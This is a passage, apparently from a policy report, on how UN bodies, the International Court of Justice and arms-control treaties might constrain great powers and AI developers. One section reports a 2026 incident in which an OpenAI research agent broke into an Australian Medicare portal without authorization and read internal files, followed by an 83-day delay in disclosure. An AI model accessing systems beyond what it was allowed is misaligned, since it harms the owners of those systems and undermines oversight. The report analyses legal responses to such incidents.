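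Wang (2025), in *Preparing the UN Security Council for Today's Challenges*, credits the procedure with bypassing a deadlocked Council and bringing about peace, but leaves out American pressure. Britain's currency was in trouble, and the United States refused to help until Britain agreed to withdraw. The world's strongest state backed the Assembly then, but it might well be the Assembly's target on AI.

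In March 2022 the Assembly used the procedure without such pressure, voting 141 to 5 to demand that Russia withdraw from Ukraine. Russia kept fighting. The Assembly later suspended Russia from the Human Rights Council and recommended a register of war damage, which European governments then helped to set up. These steps isolated Russia and preserved evidence for later claims.

In the invented case of the reckless training run, the Assembly could recommend that every country stop selling chips to the company. This would give political cover to governments that already wanted to stop, but not the legal protection of a Council order. Under Article 103 of the Charter, only obligations under the Charter override other treaties, and a recommendation does not create an obligation. A government that had promised free trade with the company's home state would therefore have to justify the ban under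 the trade agreement itself.

Since April 2022, a rule proposed by Liechtenstein has also required the Assembly's president to call a debate within ten working days of a veto, unless an emergency session is already dealing with the subject. China and Russia were the first to face such a debate, after they vetoed new sanctions on North Korea. Both defended their votes, and the sanctions stayed blocked. If the United States vetoed a resolution about one of its AI companies, its diplomats would have to defend the company's conduct in public or leave the criticism unanswered.

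### Changing the veto itself

Article 108 allows amendments to the UN Charter if two-thirds of members adopt and ratify them, but all five permanent members of the Security Council must be among those that ratify. In 1963 the General Assembly voted to enlarge the Council from 11 members to 15. France and the Soviet Union voted against, and Britain and the United States abstained. By 1965 all four had changed their minds and ratified the amendment, which left their vetoes intact.

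Wang, who heads a Chinese think tank, proposes enlarging the Security Council to 21 members by giving every G20 member a seat. A vote of at least 15 Council members and two-thirds of the General Assembly could then override a single permanent member's veto. Two permanent members voting together could still block a resolution.

This last condition matters a great deal for AI, because the United States could protect an American developer if it persuaded Britain or France to vote with it, and China could do the same with Russia. The proposal would also need an amendment, so the United States would have to ratify the loss of its own veto. Russia and the United States would give up the most because they have used the veto most often. By Wang's count, the Soviet Union and Russia cast 159 of the permanent members' 323 vetoes up to 2025, and the United States cast 93.

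Permanent members could limit their use of the veto voluntarily, without amending the UN Charter. France and Mexico have asked them to suspend their vetoes in cases of mass atrocity, and more than 120 states support a similar code of conduct. Neither covers a company training a model. Governments could write a pledge not to veto investigations of serious AI incidents, which would be easier to accept than a pledge covering orders to halt. However, a permanent member could break the pledge without legal consequences.

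### Suing a permanent member

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, hears cases only between states, and only if both have consented. A state can consent to a single case, join a treaty that sends disputes to the Court, or accept the Court's jurisdiction in advance for most legal disputes. Britain is the only permanent member of the Security Council that currently accepts jurisdiction in advance, and it makes exceptions.

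The United States used to accept the Court's jurisdiction in advance too. In April 1984 it learned that Nicaragua was about to sue over American support for the contra rebels, and it tried to exclude Central American disputes three days before Nicaragua filed the case. The Court held that this was too late, because the United States had promised six months' notice of any change. The United States then stopped taking part in the case and withdrew its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction.

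In June 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had acted unlawfully by arming the contras and mining Nicaraguan waters, and that it owed compensation. Article 94 of the UN Charter lets a winning state ask the Security Council to enforce a judgment. Nicaragua did so, and the United States vetoed the resolution. A new Nicaraguan government dropped the claim in 1991, having received no compensation.

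Australia had a better result against France, although it never won a final judgment. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand sued France over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the Pacific. The Court told France to avoid tests that dropped fallout on either country while the case continued. France tested anyway and withdrew its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction, but then announced that it would move its tests underground. In December 1974 the Court held that France's public statements were legally binding, so there was nothing left to decide. France kept its weapons programme and tested underground until 1996, but it gave up the method that did most harm to its neighbours. This suggests that a permanent member may change how it does something dangerous more readily than it will stop. The ruling may also be useful for AI, because a president who publicly promised to halt a kind of training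 could legally bind the country if the promise was clear and showed an intention to be bound.

The South China Sea case that the Philippines brought against China, decided in 2016, went to a separate tribunal of five arbitrators under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. China objected, but by ratifying the convention in 1996 it had agreed to let other parties bring certain cases without its further consent. The tribunal rejected China's claim to historic rights across most of the sea. China refused to take part and called the award void. The convention has no equivalent of Article 94, so the Philippines could not ask the Council to enforce the award on that basis.

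A treaty on AI could contain the same kind of clause. It would let a small country bring a case against China or the United States without asking permission each time, provided the country it was suing had joined the treaty. The United States, however, has never ratified the law of the sea convention.

### Advisory opinions and the Chagos Islands

Article 96 of the UN Charter lets the General Assembly get an advisory opinion from the ICJ on any legal question. The state concerned does not have to consent, and no state can veto the request. The opinion is not binding, but in it the Court interprets law that may itself be binding.

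Mauritius used this route against Britain. Britain had separated the Chagos Islands from Mauritius in 1965, before Mauritius became independent, and removed the inhabitants to make room for an American base. Mauritius could not sue, because Britain's acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction excluded disputes with Commonwealth countries, so in 2017 it persuaded the Assembly to ask the Court for an advisory opinion. The Court advised in February 2019 that Britain must end its administration of the islands as rapidly as possible. The Assembly then gave Britain six months to leave, but Britain ignored the deadline.

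The opinion had effects later. In 2021 a tribunal on the law of the sea treated Mauritius's sovereignty as settled, which made Britain's position harder to defend. Britain opened negotiations in 2022 and signed a treaty in May 2025 that recognized Mauritian sovereignty and kept the base on Diego Garcia, the largest island, for 99 years.

The treaty is still not in force. Melley's *What to know about the deal by Britain to surrender the Chagos* (2026) reports that Trump criticized it in January and called it a "terrible deal" in September, after which Britain's defence secretary said it could not go ahead without American support. The Institute for Security Studies' *Has Mauritius Lost Its Agency in the Chagos Deal?* (2026) links the American reversal to disputes over Greenland and to Britain's refusal to let the United States use the island for attacks on Iran. The Rio Times' *Mauritius and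 UK Set Year-End Chagos Plan* (2026) reports that on 4 November the British and Mauritian prime ministers agreed only to work on a shared plan by the end of the year. By late November, according to ANI's *Mauritius Sets December Deadline for Chagos Archipelago Agreement Deal* (2026), Mauritius was talking of "another course of action" if that effort failed. Santos's *Chagos Islands Deal Review* (2026) argues that the agreement is not legally dead. Mauritius has still been waiting for more than seven years since the opinion.

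So the advisory opinion helped move Britain, a permanent member, a long way on who owned the islands, but not on the military base. The United States, another permanent member, was able to hold up the result even though the opinion was not about it. An opinion about American AI companies would have to change American policy directly.

### From smoke and carbon to AI

The most promising question for the Court would be whether governments have a duty to control AI developers. International law already contains a general duty of due diligence, which requires a state to take reasonable care that activities under its control do not seriously harm other states. A negligent state can breach this duty even if a private company did the damage.

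An early case closely resembles the AI problem. Fumes from a private smelter at Trail, Canada, were damaging farms across the border in the United States. The two governments agreed to arbitration, and the tribunal held Canada responsible. In 1941 it also limited emissions and required instruments to monitor them. An international tribunal had, in effect, regulated one company's plant at the request of the United States, but it could do so only because Canada had consented.

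In July 2025 the ICJ applied the duty to climate change in a unanimous advisory opinion. It said that states must use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate, and that failing to regulate private emitters can breach that duty. Law students in the Pacific began the campaign for the opinion, and Vanuatu led it through the General Assembly. Part of the duty comes from customary law, which arises from what states do in the belief that the law requires it. That part also applies to countries that have left the climate treaties.

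Some of this reasoning applies easily to AI. A government can license data centres just as it can license coal mines. Causation may also be easier to show for AI than for climate harm, because investigators can sometimes use computer logs to trace a server's damage to one AI agent, whereas everyone's carbon mixes in the same atmosphere.

Other steps are harder:

- *The kind of harm.* The climate opinion concerned the environment. A lawyer would need to connect it with the Court's broader statement in the Albanian mines case, that a state must not knowingly let its territory be used to violate other states' rights. Governments disagree about how far this binds them in cyberspace, and the UN's norms of 2015 express it there as a voluntary expectation.
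- *What a government should have foreseen.* Climate scientists had decades of assessments that governments had approved line by line. After the break-ins of 2026 a government can hardly call another one unforeseeable, but experts still disagree about an irreversible loss of control.
- *What counts as reasonable care.* The Court could judge climate policies partly by the treaties that governments had signed. No comparable treaty exists for AI. The common tests that Amodei requested would give judges something to measure governments against.

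An opinion would also take time, since the Court needed about 20 months to answer the Chagos question and nearly 28 to answer the climate one. Developers would probably have replaced any particular model before the judges answered, so a question about the general duty to supervise developers would be better than one about a single model.

Due diligence also requires only reasonable care, a limit that matters most for the worst risks. A state that supervised a developer carefully would not have broken the duty if the model escaped anyway.

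### The Medicare portal

These rules might apply to an incident in Australia, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs from nearly 100 pages of emails and messages that a minister released in November. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. There it found a way to make the server carry out its instructions without a password. It read parts of internal program files, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patients' records.

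OpenAI had documented the incident by 12 August. It told Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, by emailing an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff noticed the email almost 36 hours later, and the news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email was sent.

Australia could consider four main claims:

| Claim | Against | What Australia would have to prove | Main difficulty |
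|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to data, a crime | OpenAI | That the company meant to get in and knew it had no permission | Nobody at OpenAI appears to have ordered the break-in |
| Negligence | OpenAI | That carelessness caused a loss | The loss was small |
| Responsibility for the break-in itself | United States | That the US government directed or controlled the agent | A private company was running it |
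| Failure of due diligence | United States | That the government should have foreseen serious harm and did too little | The harm was minor, and no court clearly has jurisdiction |

The third claim would almost certainly fail. In the Nicaragua case, the ICJ held that even financing and arming the contras did not make the United States responsible for everything they did, because it lacked "effective control" of the operations in question. The US government had much less to do with OpenAI's research task than with the contras. Haataja's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*, a paper for the Australian Army, warns that AI makes cyber tools more likely to have unintended effects. It covers tools that states use, so its analysis would matter more if an intelligence agency had been running the agent.

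A due diligence claim would be stronger after the next incident. In June few officials had seen an AI agent break into a foreign government's system by accident. The United States now knows that this can happen, and if it did nothing, it would find it harder to say it had taken reasonable care.

Claims under Australian law avoid the problem of jurisdiction over the United States, and Mallesons, a law firm, says that organizations in Australia will often be liable for what their AI agents do. Criminal law is a worse fit because it usually depends on what somebody intended. Lowenstein, an American law firm, suggested in August that US anti-hacking law might apply to earlier incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, but only American authorities could prosecute under it.

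Every claim would depend on evidence that OpenAI held. Australia had its own server logs, but its officials had not noticed the intrusion. At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. When Britain faced a similar problem in the Albanian mines case, the ICJ let it rely more freely on circumstantial evidence because Albania controlled the territory where the direct evidence lay. Such leeway would not help a claimant that did not know anything had happened.

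### What Australia did

Australia's public response focused on OpenAI and Australian law. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained directly to Altman and ordered a review to consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). PM&C's *Terms of Reference*, from the prime minister's department, also linked the review to Australia's work on common global standards for reporting AI incidents.

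OpenAI apologised at the hearing. Kwon said that the company had waited because it wanted to understand the incident first, and that this had been a mistake. The company confirmed that its agents had got data, some of it non-public, from at least five Australian government websites. By then it had notified more than 100 organizations around the world of similar incidents. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports that OpenAI told the state of New South Wales about a later hack within 48 hours. Publicity brought about this real change in behaviour without any ruling.

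The hearing also showed the limits of a foreign parliament's power. An Australian committee has no practical way to compel a witness who stays in California. Altman declined to attend, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, and Kwon flew in instead. Reuters reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian Senate inquiry on AI* (2026) that a separate Senate inquiry could only invite Altman and Amodei in writing.

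Nobody has charged OpenAI. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. It also claims that the agent broke no current law, but that seems unsettled. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Albanese avoided the question when reporters asked.

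On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced a regulator that could punish companies for failing to report incidents quickly or for refusing independent checks. The government will also consider a new crime of failing to prevent harm by an AI model. Prosecutors would have to prove that a company had not taken reasonable steps, but not that anyone intended the break-in. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said a company should never be able to argue that it "didn't know the computer was loaded". The government plans to introduce its AI legislation in 2027, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. OpenAI and Anthropic had both told parliament they would welcome a duty to report.

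### What an injured state may do by itself

If the United States broke a duty of due diligence, Australia could respond without first going to a court or the Council. International law allows countermeasures, which are acts that would normally break a duty to another state but are lawful as a response to that state's own breach. For instance, Australia has promised in a trade agreement to let American companies compete for many government contracts. It could suspend that promise for AI companies until the United States supervised them properly.

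The UN's International Law Commission set out the usual conditions for responding to a breach in 2001. The injured state must first ask the other to comply and offer to negotiate, though it can take urgent steps to protect its rights. It may not use force, its response must be in proportion to the injury, and it must stop once the other state complies. These conditions leave Australia little room to respond to a breach that Albanese described as minor.

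A judgment or an advisory opinion would make countermeasures safer to use. A state that takes them without one is judging its own case, and if it is wrong that the other state broke the law, its own countermeasures are unlawful. An opinion could also encourage many states to act together. In the climate case, the ICJ said that every state has a legal interest in protecting the climate, so even a state that has suffered no special damage can demand that a breach stop. Whether such states can also take countermeasures is still disputed.

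None of this would reliably stop a training run that had already begun. The ICJ can act fast when it has jurisdiction, but its orders may not be obeyed. In March 1999 Germany asked it to save Walter LaGrand, a German citizen on death row in Arizona who had not been told of his right to contact his consulate. The United States had accepted the Court's jurisdiction over such cases by treaty, and within about a day the judges ordered it to do everything it could to delay the execution. Arizona executed him that evening. The Court later ruled that its order was binding, and in 2005 the United States withdrew from the part of the treaty that had let Germany sue.

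## Whether great powers have kept limits on dangerous technology

Courts have seldom made a permanent member of the Security Council give up something it valued. Treaties have done somewhat better. Great powers have at times agreed to limit their own weapons and then kept to the limits for years. Seven cases since 1946 show what persuaded them, how they checked each other and what happened afterwards, but seven cases are too few to show how often treaties work. Statistical studies cover many more treaties, but hardly any of those limited a great power's weapons.

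### The offer to give up the bomb

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage the world's uranium mines and dangerous nuclear plants, license the rest and send inspectors everywhere. Under his plan, no country could veto punishment for breaking the rules. The American scientists behind the original idea feared an arms race because they expected other countries to work out how to build a bomb.

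The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on what should happen first. The United States would destroy its bombs only after the authority was working, so the Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and stop its own project while the United States still had bombs. The Soviet Union wanted a ban first and controls later, which meant the United States would have lost its lead before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. The Soviet Union also refused to give up its veto.

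In December 1946 the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan for international control of atomic energy by 10 votes to 0, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan needed Soviet consent, so it never took effect, and the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. An AGI agreement would raise the same problem, since one country is ahead and each would prefer that the limits start on a different date.

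### A ban on tests in the air

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 was far less ambitious. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Fallout, which had left radioactive strontium in children's teeth, had alarmed voters, and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both superpowers.

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty did not need inspectors because each side could detect the banned tests from outside the other's territory, using aircraft, satellites and other instruments. Underground tests were hard to tell from earthquakes. The Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year and the Soviets offered two or three, so underground tests stayed legal.

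All three countries largely kept the ban, though some underground tests leaked fallout across borders. France and China never joined, and China held the world's last atmospheric test in 1980. The treaty ended most of the fallout but did little to slow the arms race. The three countries went on developing weapons, and the United States carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it.

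### Inspectors for everyone else

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 mainly limits countries other than the great powers. The five recognized nuclear-weapon states may keep their weapons, but they must not help others get them and must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted the treaty because each new nuclear state would have made war more likely and reduced the advantage they had from their own weapons.

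IAEA inspectors check states without nuclear weapons partly by bookkeeping. A government declares how much uranium and plutonium it has, and inspectors measure samples, count fuel rods and review footage from their cameras to check that the amounts match. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, so it tries to detect quickly if that much goes missing. Before 1991, inspectors missed a secret programme in Iraq because they were looking mainly at declared material. Many countries have since given them wider access. The five nuclear-weapon states admit inspectors only to sites they choose to offer.

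When the IAEA's board reports a country to the Security Council, the Council's response depends on its permanent members. The board reported Iran in early 2006, and all five voted for sanctions that December. It had reported North Korea in 1993, but China resisted sanctions, and the Council imposed none until 2006, the year of North Korea's first nuclear test.

President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only nine have them now, a considerable success even if the Non-Proliferation Treaty deserves only part of the credit. The great powers have been less successful in keeping their own promise to disarm. The nine countries had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, 90% of them American or Russian, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). That is far below the Cold War peak, but most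 of the reductions came from deals between Washington and Moscow or from decisions each made alone.

In May 2026 the treaty's members failed to agree on a final document for the third review conference in a row. AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) also reported that Iran had not let inspectors into the sites that the United States bombed in June 2025. Goodman notes in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (2026) that each conference stalled over a single regional issue, so the failures are weaker evidence of decline than they look. The loss of access in Iran is more serious, because the IAEA cannot account for nuclear material without inspecting it.

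### Germs and poison gas

The Biological Weapons Convention, unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, has no inspectors. A government that suspects cheating can complain to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation. President Nixon had ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, three years before the treaty. The United States had nuclear weapons and did not want poorer countries to acquire a cheap alternative.

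The Soviet Union expanded its secret biological weapons programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, partly through Biopreparat, an organization that posed as a civilian business. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth but grasped the size of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992. Negotiators later drafted a protocol on inspections, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that inspectors would fail to catch violations and would endanger military and commercial secrets.

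Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 watched the destruction of stockpiles and still visit chemical plants. Russia finished destroying its declared weapons in 2017 and the United States in 2023, both well after the final deadline of 2012. Great powers had seldom destroyed so many of their own weapons under international supervision, but they had little use for these weapons. Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile in 1985, eight years before the treaty.

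Even so, inspectors did not find everything. In 2018 Britain accused Russia of poisoning a former spy in Salisbury with a military nerve agent it had never declared, but Russia denied this. No government has ever requested a challenge inspection under the convention, and a 1998 American law lets the president refuse one on national security grounds.

The worst known cheating took place under the treaty without inspectors, as institutionalists would expect. But two treaties are too few to prove them right, and the Salisbury case suggests that a small programme can escape detection even under a treaty with inspectors.

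### Chemicals that had replacements

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans that damage the ozone layer. Scientists had reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica two years earlier, and everyone faced a higher risk of skin cancer if the damage spread. A few companies made most of the CFCs. The largest, DuPont, expected to sell the replacements, so an international limit could also benefit it.

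The Montreal Protocol at first required industrialized countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Later amendments required a complete phase-out and added money for poorer countries. Members report their production and trade every year. They may not trade CFCs with non-members, which made it expensive to stay out. *Lessons for COP30*, an article on the environmental site Earth.Org, says that countries have phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances.

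This case is particularly relevant to AI because outsiders detected a breach inside a great power without sending in inspectors. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, were rising. Using monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan, researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions had dropped sharply by 2019. It helped that the government had no reason to protect the factories.

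### New START and its end

New START, which the American and Russian presidents signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 nuclear warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each side once had around 12,000 warheads, according to Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator, in an interview with Connecticut Public (2026). Neither needed that many anymore, and a treaty made each side's plans easier for the other to predict.

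The two countries kept a database of their weapons, sent each other more than 25,000 notices about weapons movements, and could each carry out 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could choose a missile and count the warheads on it. The warheads stayed under covers so that inspectors could count them without learning their design.

Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation over American support for Ukraine, and the United States then withheld its data too, according to NTI, a non-profit group that works on nuclear security. Each side could still count the other's missiles and bombers by satellite. It was much harder to know how many warheads each missile carried, as Deep Cuts' *After New START* explains. American officials thought Russia might have gone slightly over the warhead limit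 at times in 2024, but they had "high confidence" that it had not exceeded the treaty's limits on a large scale, according to Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*.

New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. Putin had offered to observe its limits for another year, but Trump turned him down. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reported that Trump called the treaty a "bad deal" and that a senior American official, Thomas DiNanno, said it made no sense to limit only the United States and Russia while China was building up. China's arsenal had grown from about 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600, according to Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). DiNanno also objected that New START did not cover Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons.

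The expiry of New START did not force the United States or Russia to start an arms race immediately. A week later, Russia's foreign minister said his country would respect the treaty's limits as long as the United States did. But the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Expiration of US-Russia Agreement Could Trigger Rapid, Dangerous Nuclear Arms Race* warns that the two countries could deploy hundreds of extra warheads within weeks. By December there were still no negotiations on a replacement, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New START, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

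This record partly supports both realists and institutionalists. The United States kept to the treaty's limits for years while China's arsenal grew, and Russia roughly kept to them for almost six years without inspectors, even while fighting a country that the United States was arming. Realists would find that a little surprising, although neither country was giving up anything vital. Once American officials decided that the balance had shifted, they let the treaty lapse, as realists would expect.

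### Promises that cost little

Nixon renounced biological weapons before the treaty that banned them, and Congress did much the same with chemical weapons. This suggests that governments may often promise only what they already meant to do. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) made this argument about treaties in general in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* They were answering scholars, including Abram and Antonia Chayes, who had found that states usually comply with treaties and rarely need the threat of punishment. The Chayeses attributed most breaches to vague wording, weak administration or changing circumstances, and argued that governments should therefore respond with help and persuasion.

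Downs and colleagues compared judging treaties by their compliance rates to judging school orchestras by their wrong notes. An orchestra that rehearses less may make no more mistakes than before because it has switched to easier music, not because rehearsals are useless. States also choose what to attempt, so a high compliance rate may mean only that they avoid difficult treaties. Accounting for this requires knowing a treaty's "depth", which is how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

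They illustrated the problem with two countries that each charge tariffs of 100%. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each gains more if it cheats while the other complies. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the deal. In their example, a cut of 5% holds if cheating would end cooperation for two periods, such as two years. Even a threat to end it forever would support a cut of only about 37%. The exact figures depend on their assumptions, but the example shows why a deep AI agreement would need a much stronger deterrent than a promise to exchange information.

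Early nuclear treaties fit this argument well. SALT I, signed in 1972, froze the number of land-based missile launchers at roughly what each superpower already had or was building. SALT II, signed in 1979, would have let the number of nuclear weapons grow by 50–70%. A later treaty, START, cut warheads by about 40%, but Downs and colleagues doubt that it proves much, because the Soviet system that had built the weapons was collapsing. Their doubt is less convincing for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, because the superpowers agreed to eliminate a whole class of missiles in 1987, four years before the Soviet Union broke up. The United States left the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it.

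They also discount the Montreal Protocol, because most of the emissions cuts came before countries ratified it. That objection applies more to the original target than to the later phase-out, which went well beyond what governments had planned in 1987.

Downs and colleagues went back to the naval limits that five powers agreed in Washington in 1922 for an example of an ambitious treaty that states often broke. Japan built a cruiser 20% heavier than it had announced, Italy did the same, and two American aircraft carriers weighed about 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000. The Americans detected few of the Japanese violations and did little about those they knew of. The paper's example of the giant battleship *Yamato* is a poor one, because Japan began building it in 1937, after the treaty had expired.

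### What happens across many treaties

The largest statistical study of treaties' effects is *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022). The researchers searched 11 databases, screened 24,096 records and found 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effects. Of these, 82 gave enough detail for their results to be combined in a meta-analysis. One of the researchers told Nautilus, in *Do International Treaties Work*, that they analysed 53 treaties.

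Treaties on trade and finance consistently had the intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security did not have measurable effects on average, and a few may have done harm. Outside trade and finance, the researchers compared four features that negotiators can write into a treaty:

| Feature | Linked to better results? |
|---|---|
| Enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion | Yes |
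| Procedures for complaints | No |
| Oversight | No |
| Transparency | No |

This counts against the hope that reports and inspections will be enough, and against Keohane's emphasis on information. Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* has two more findings that matter for AI. Treaties seemed to do less when more countries helped negotiate them, and those negotiated through UN agencies had no measurable effects. Supporters of a deal between the United States and China could cite both findings. But economic organizations mostly produce economic treaties, so some of the UN's poor results may be due to the subjects it deals with.

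The study provides very little evidence about arms control between great powers. It covered only treaties with more than two parties, which leaves out New START, SALT and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. An average across all members also doesn't show what the most powerful ones did. A treaty might also have had an effect that researchers could not measure, particularly if few people had studied that treaty.

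The results are also better evidence that an effect exists than of how large it is. To compare studies of subjects as different as child labour and pollution, the researchers converted each result to a Z-statistic, which measures how far it is from zero relative to its uncertainty. A small effect can get a high score if the study has enough data. The finding on enforcement has a weakness too, because governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep.

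Other researchers have tried to separate a treaty's effect from its members' existing plans. Beth Simmons, who had reviewed the field in *Compliance with International Agreements* (1998), later found that governments that accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting foreign payments were less likely to do so. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that much of the difference came from which governments had chosen to accept the rule. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu allowed for this and still found that membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty made countries less likely to seek nuclear weapons. This is good evidence that a security treaty can change behaviour, though the countries whose behaviour changed did not include the five that the treaty allows to keep nuclear weapons.

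### The limits nobody agreed

Six of the seven cases above ended in a treaty, which makes great powers look more willing to accept limits than they are. There are many other dangerous technologies that governments have never agreed to limit, and these get less attention because there is no treaty to study. Finding out what made agreement possible also requires looking at cases where governments failed to agree.

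When the SALT talks began in 1969, the United States was ahead in the technology for missiles that carry several warheads, each aimed at a different target, and it did not try hard to get a ban. SALT I did not limit multiple warheads. The Soviet Union soon had such missiles too, and because its missiles were larger, they could carry more warheads. American planners began to worry that a surprise attack could destroy their missiles in the ground. Henry Kissinger, who had led American policy in the talks, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about the consequences.

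The United States kept its lead in these missiles for only a few years before its rival had them too. An American official who expects to stay ahead in AI could be making the same mistake, though the official could answer that AGI, unlike the missiles, might make the lead permanent.

### How AGI compares

Five conditions helped great powers accept limits in the past. AGI meets some of them better than others:

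| Condition | Earlier example | Does AGI meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared danger | Fallout and ozone loss threatened everyone | Partly | AI agents have broken into foreign systems, but governments disagree about the risk of catastrophe |
| Few parties | Three countries negotiated the test ban | Mostly, for now | Two countries have nearly all the frontier developers, but training is getting cheaper |
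| Available substitutes | Underground tests and replacements for CFCs | Partly | Existing models and narrow AI offer many of the benefits, but not a military lead |
| Workable checks | Detecting tests from abroad and counting warheads | Partly | Outsiders can find large data centres more easily than secret research |
| No decisive advantage lost | Nuclear powers could do without poison gas | No | Both governments see AI as central to their future power |

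These conditions come from a handful of cases, so adding up the scores would be misleading. The Baruch Plan suggests which ones matter most. In 1946 the danger was obvious and very few countries could build a bomb, yet the plan failed because each side feared that the other would gain an advantage and neither trusted the proposed checks. The missiles with several warheads also did not meet the last condition, which is the one on which AGI scores worst.

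The prospects for limiting AGI could change, because they depend partly on what governments believe. If American and Chinese leaders came to think that nobody could control AGI, being first to build it would no longer look like an advantage. Scientists could measure the damage from nuclear fallout and ozone loss, so governments did not have to rely on predictions alone. After an irreversible loss of control over AGI, it would be too late to act on such evidence. A serious but limited accident might persuade governments to accept restrictions, as the Cuban missile crisis helped to persuade Kennedy and Khrushchev.

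A treaty with few parties can also fail when a country outside it grows strong. New START had only two parties, and American officials abandoned it because China had become too strong to leave out. China has long refused to join such talks, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller, and Britain and France have been reluctant for the same reason. ECFR's *From declaration to feasibility* discusses one possible way to include China, a voluntary cap of 700 deployed missiles and bombers for the United States, Russia and China. China is unlikely to reach that cap anyway, so Downs and colleagues would call it a shallow promise. An AI limit well above China's current level would attract China for the same reason, but would restrain only the United States at first.

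A narrower limit would do better on most of these conditions than a halt to AGI. For example, if Russia joined the American and Chinese promise of 2024 to keep decisions on nuclear weapons under human control, none of the three would have to slow its developers, and all would be safer from an accidental war. Compliance would be hard to check, because nobody outside a command bunker can see whether an officer or a program made the decision. Russia was discussing a commitment to restrict AI in nuclear arsenals with China and the United States, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026), citing a South China Morning Post report. Eight days after that report, the three presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. Their joint statement set out no steps to limit their arsenals or manage those risks, according to Arms Control Association's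 *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

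## Whether the UN is gaining or losing the capacity to act

During the Cold War the superpowers negotiated most of their arms limits with each other, but they relied on the IAEA to check that other countries were not building nuclear weapons. An AI agreement might need similar help. Since 2023 the UN has gained a scientific panel on AI, an annual conference on the subject and a regular debate in the Security Council. It has also lost staff, funding and much of its American support.

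### Security Council debates on AI

The UN Security Council first met on AI in July 2023, in a meeting chaired by James Cleverly, the British foreign secretary. China did not want AI to become a "runaway horse", and the United States warned about censorship and repression, according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, chaired the next meeting in December 2024.

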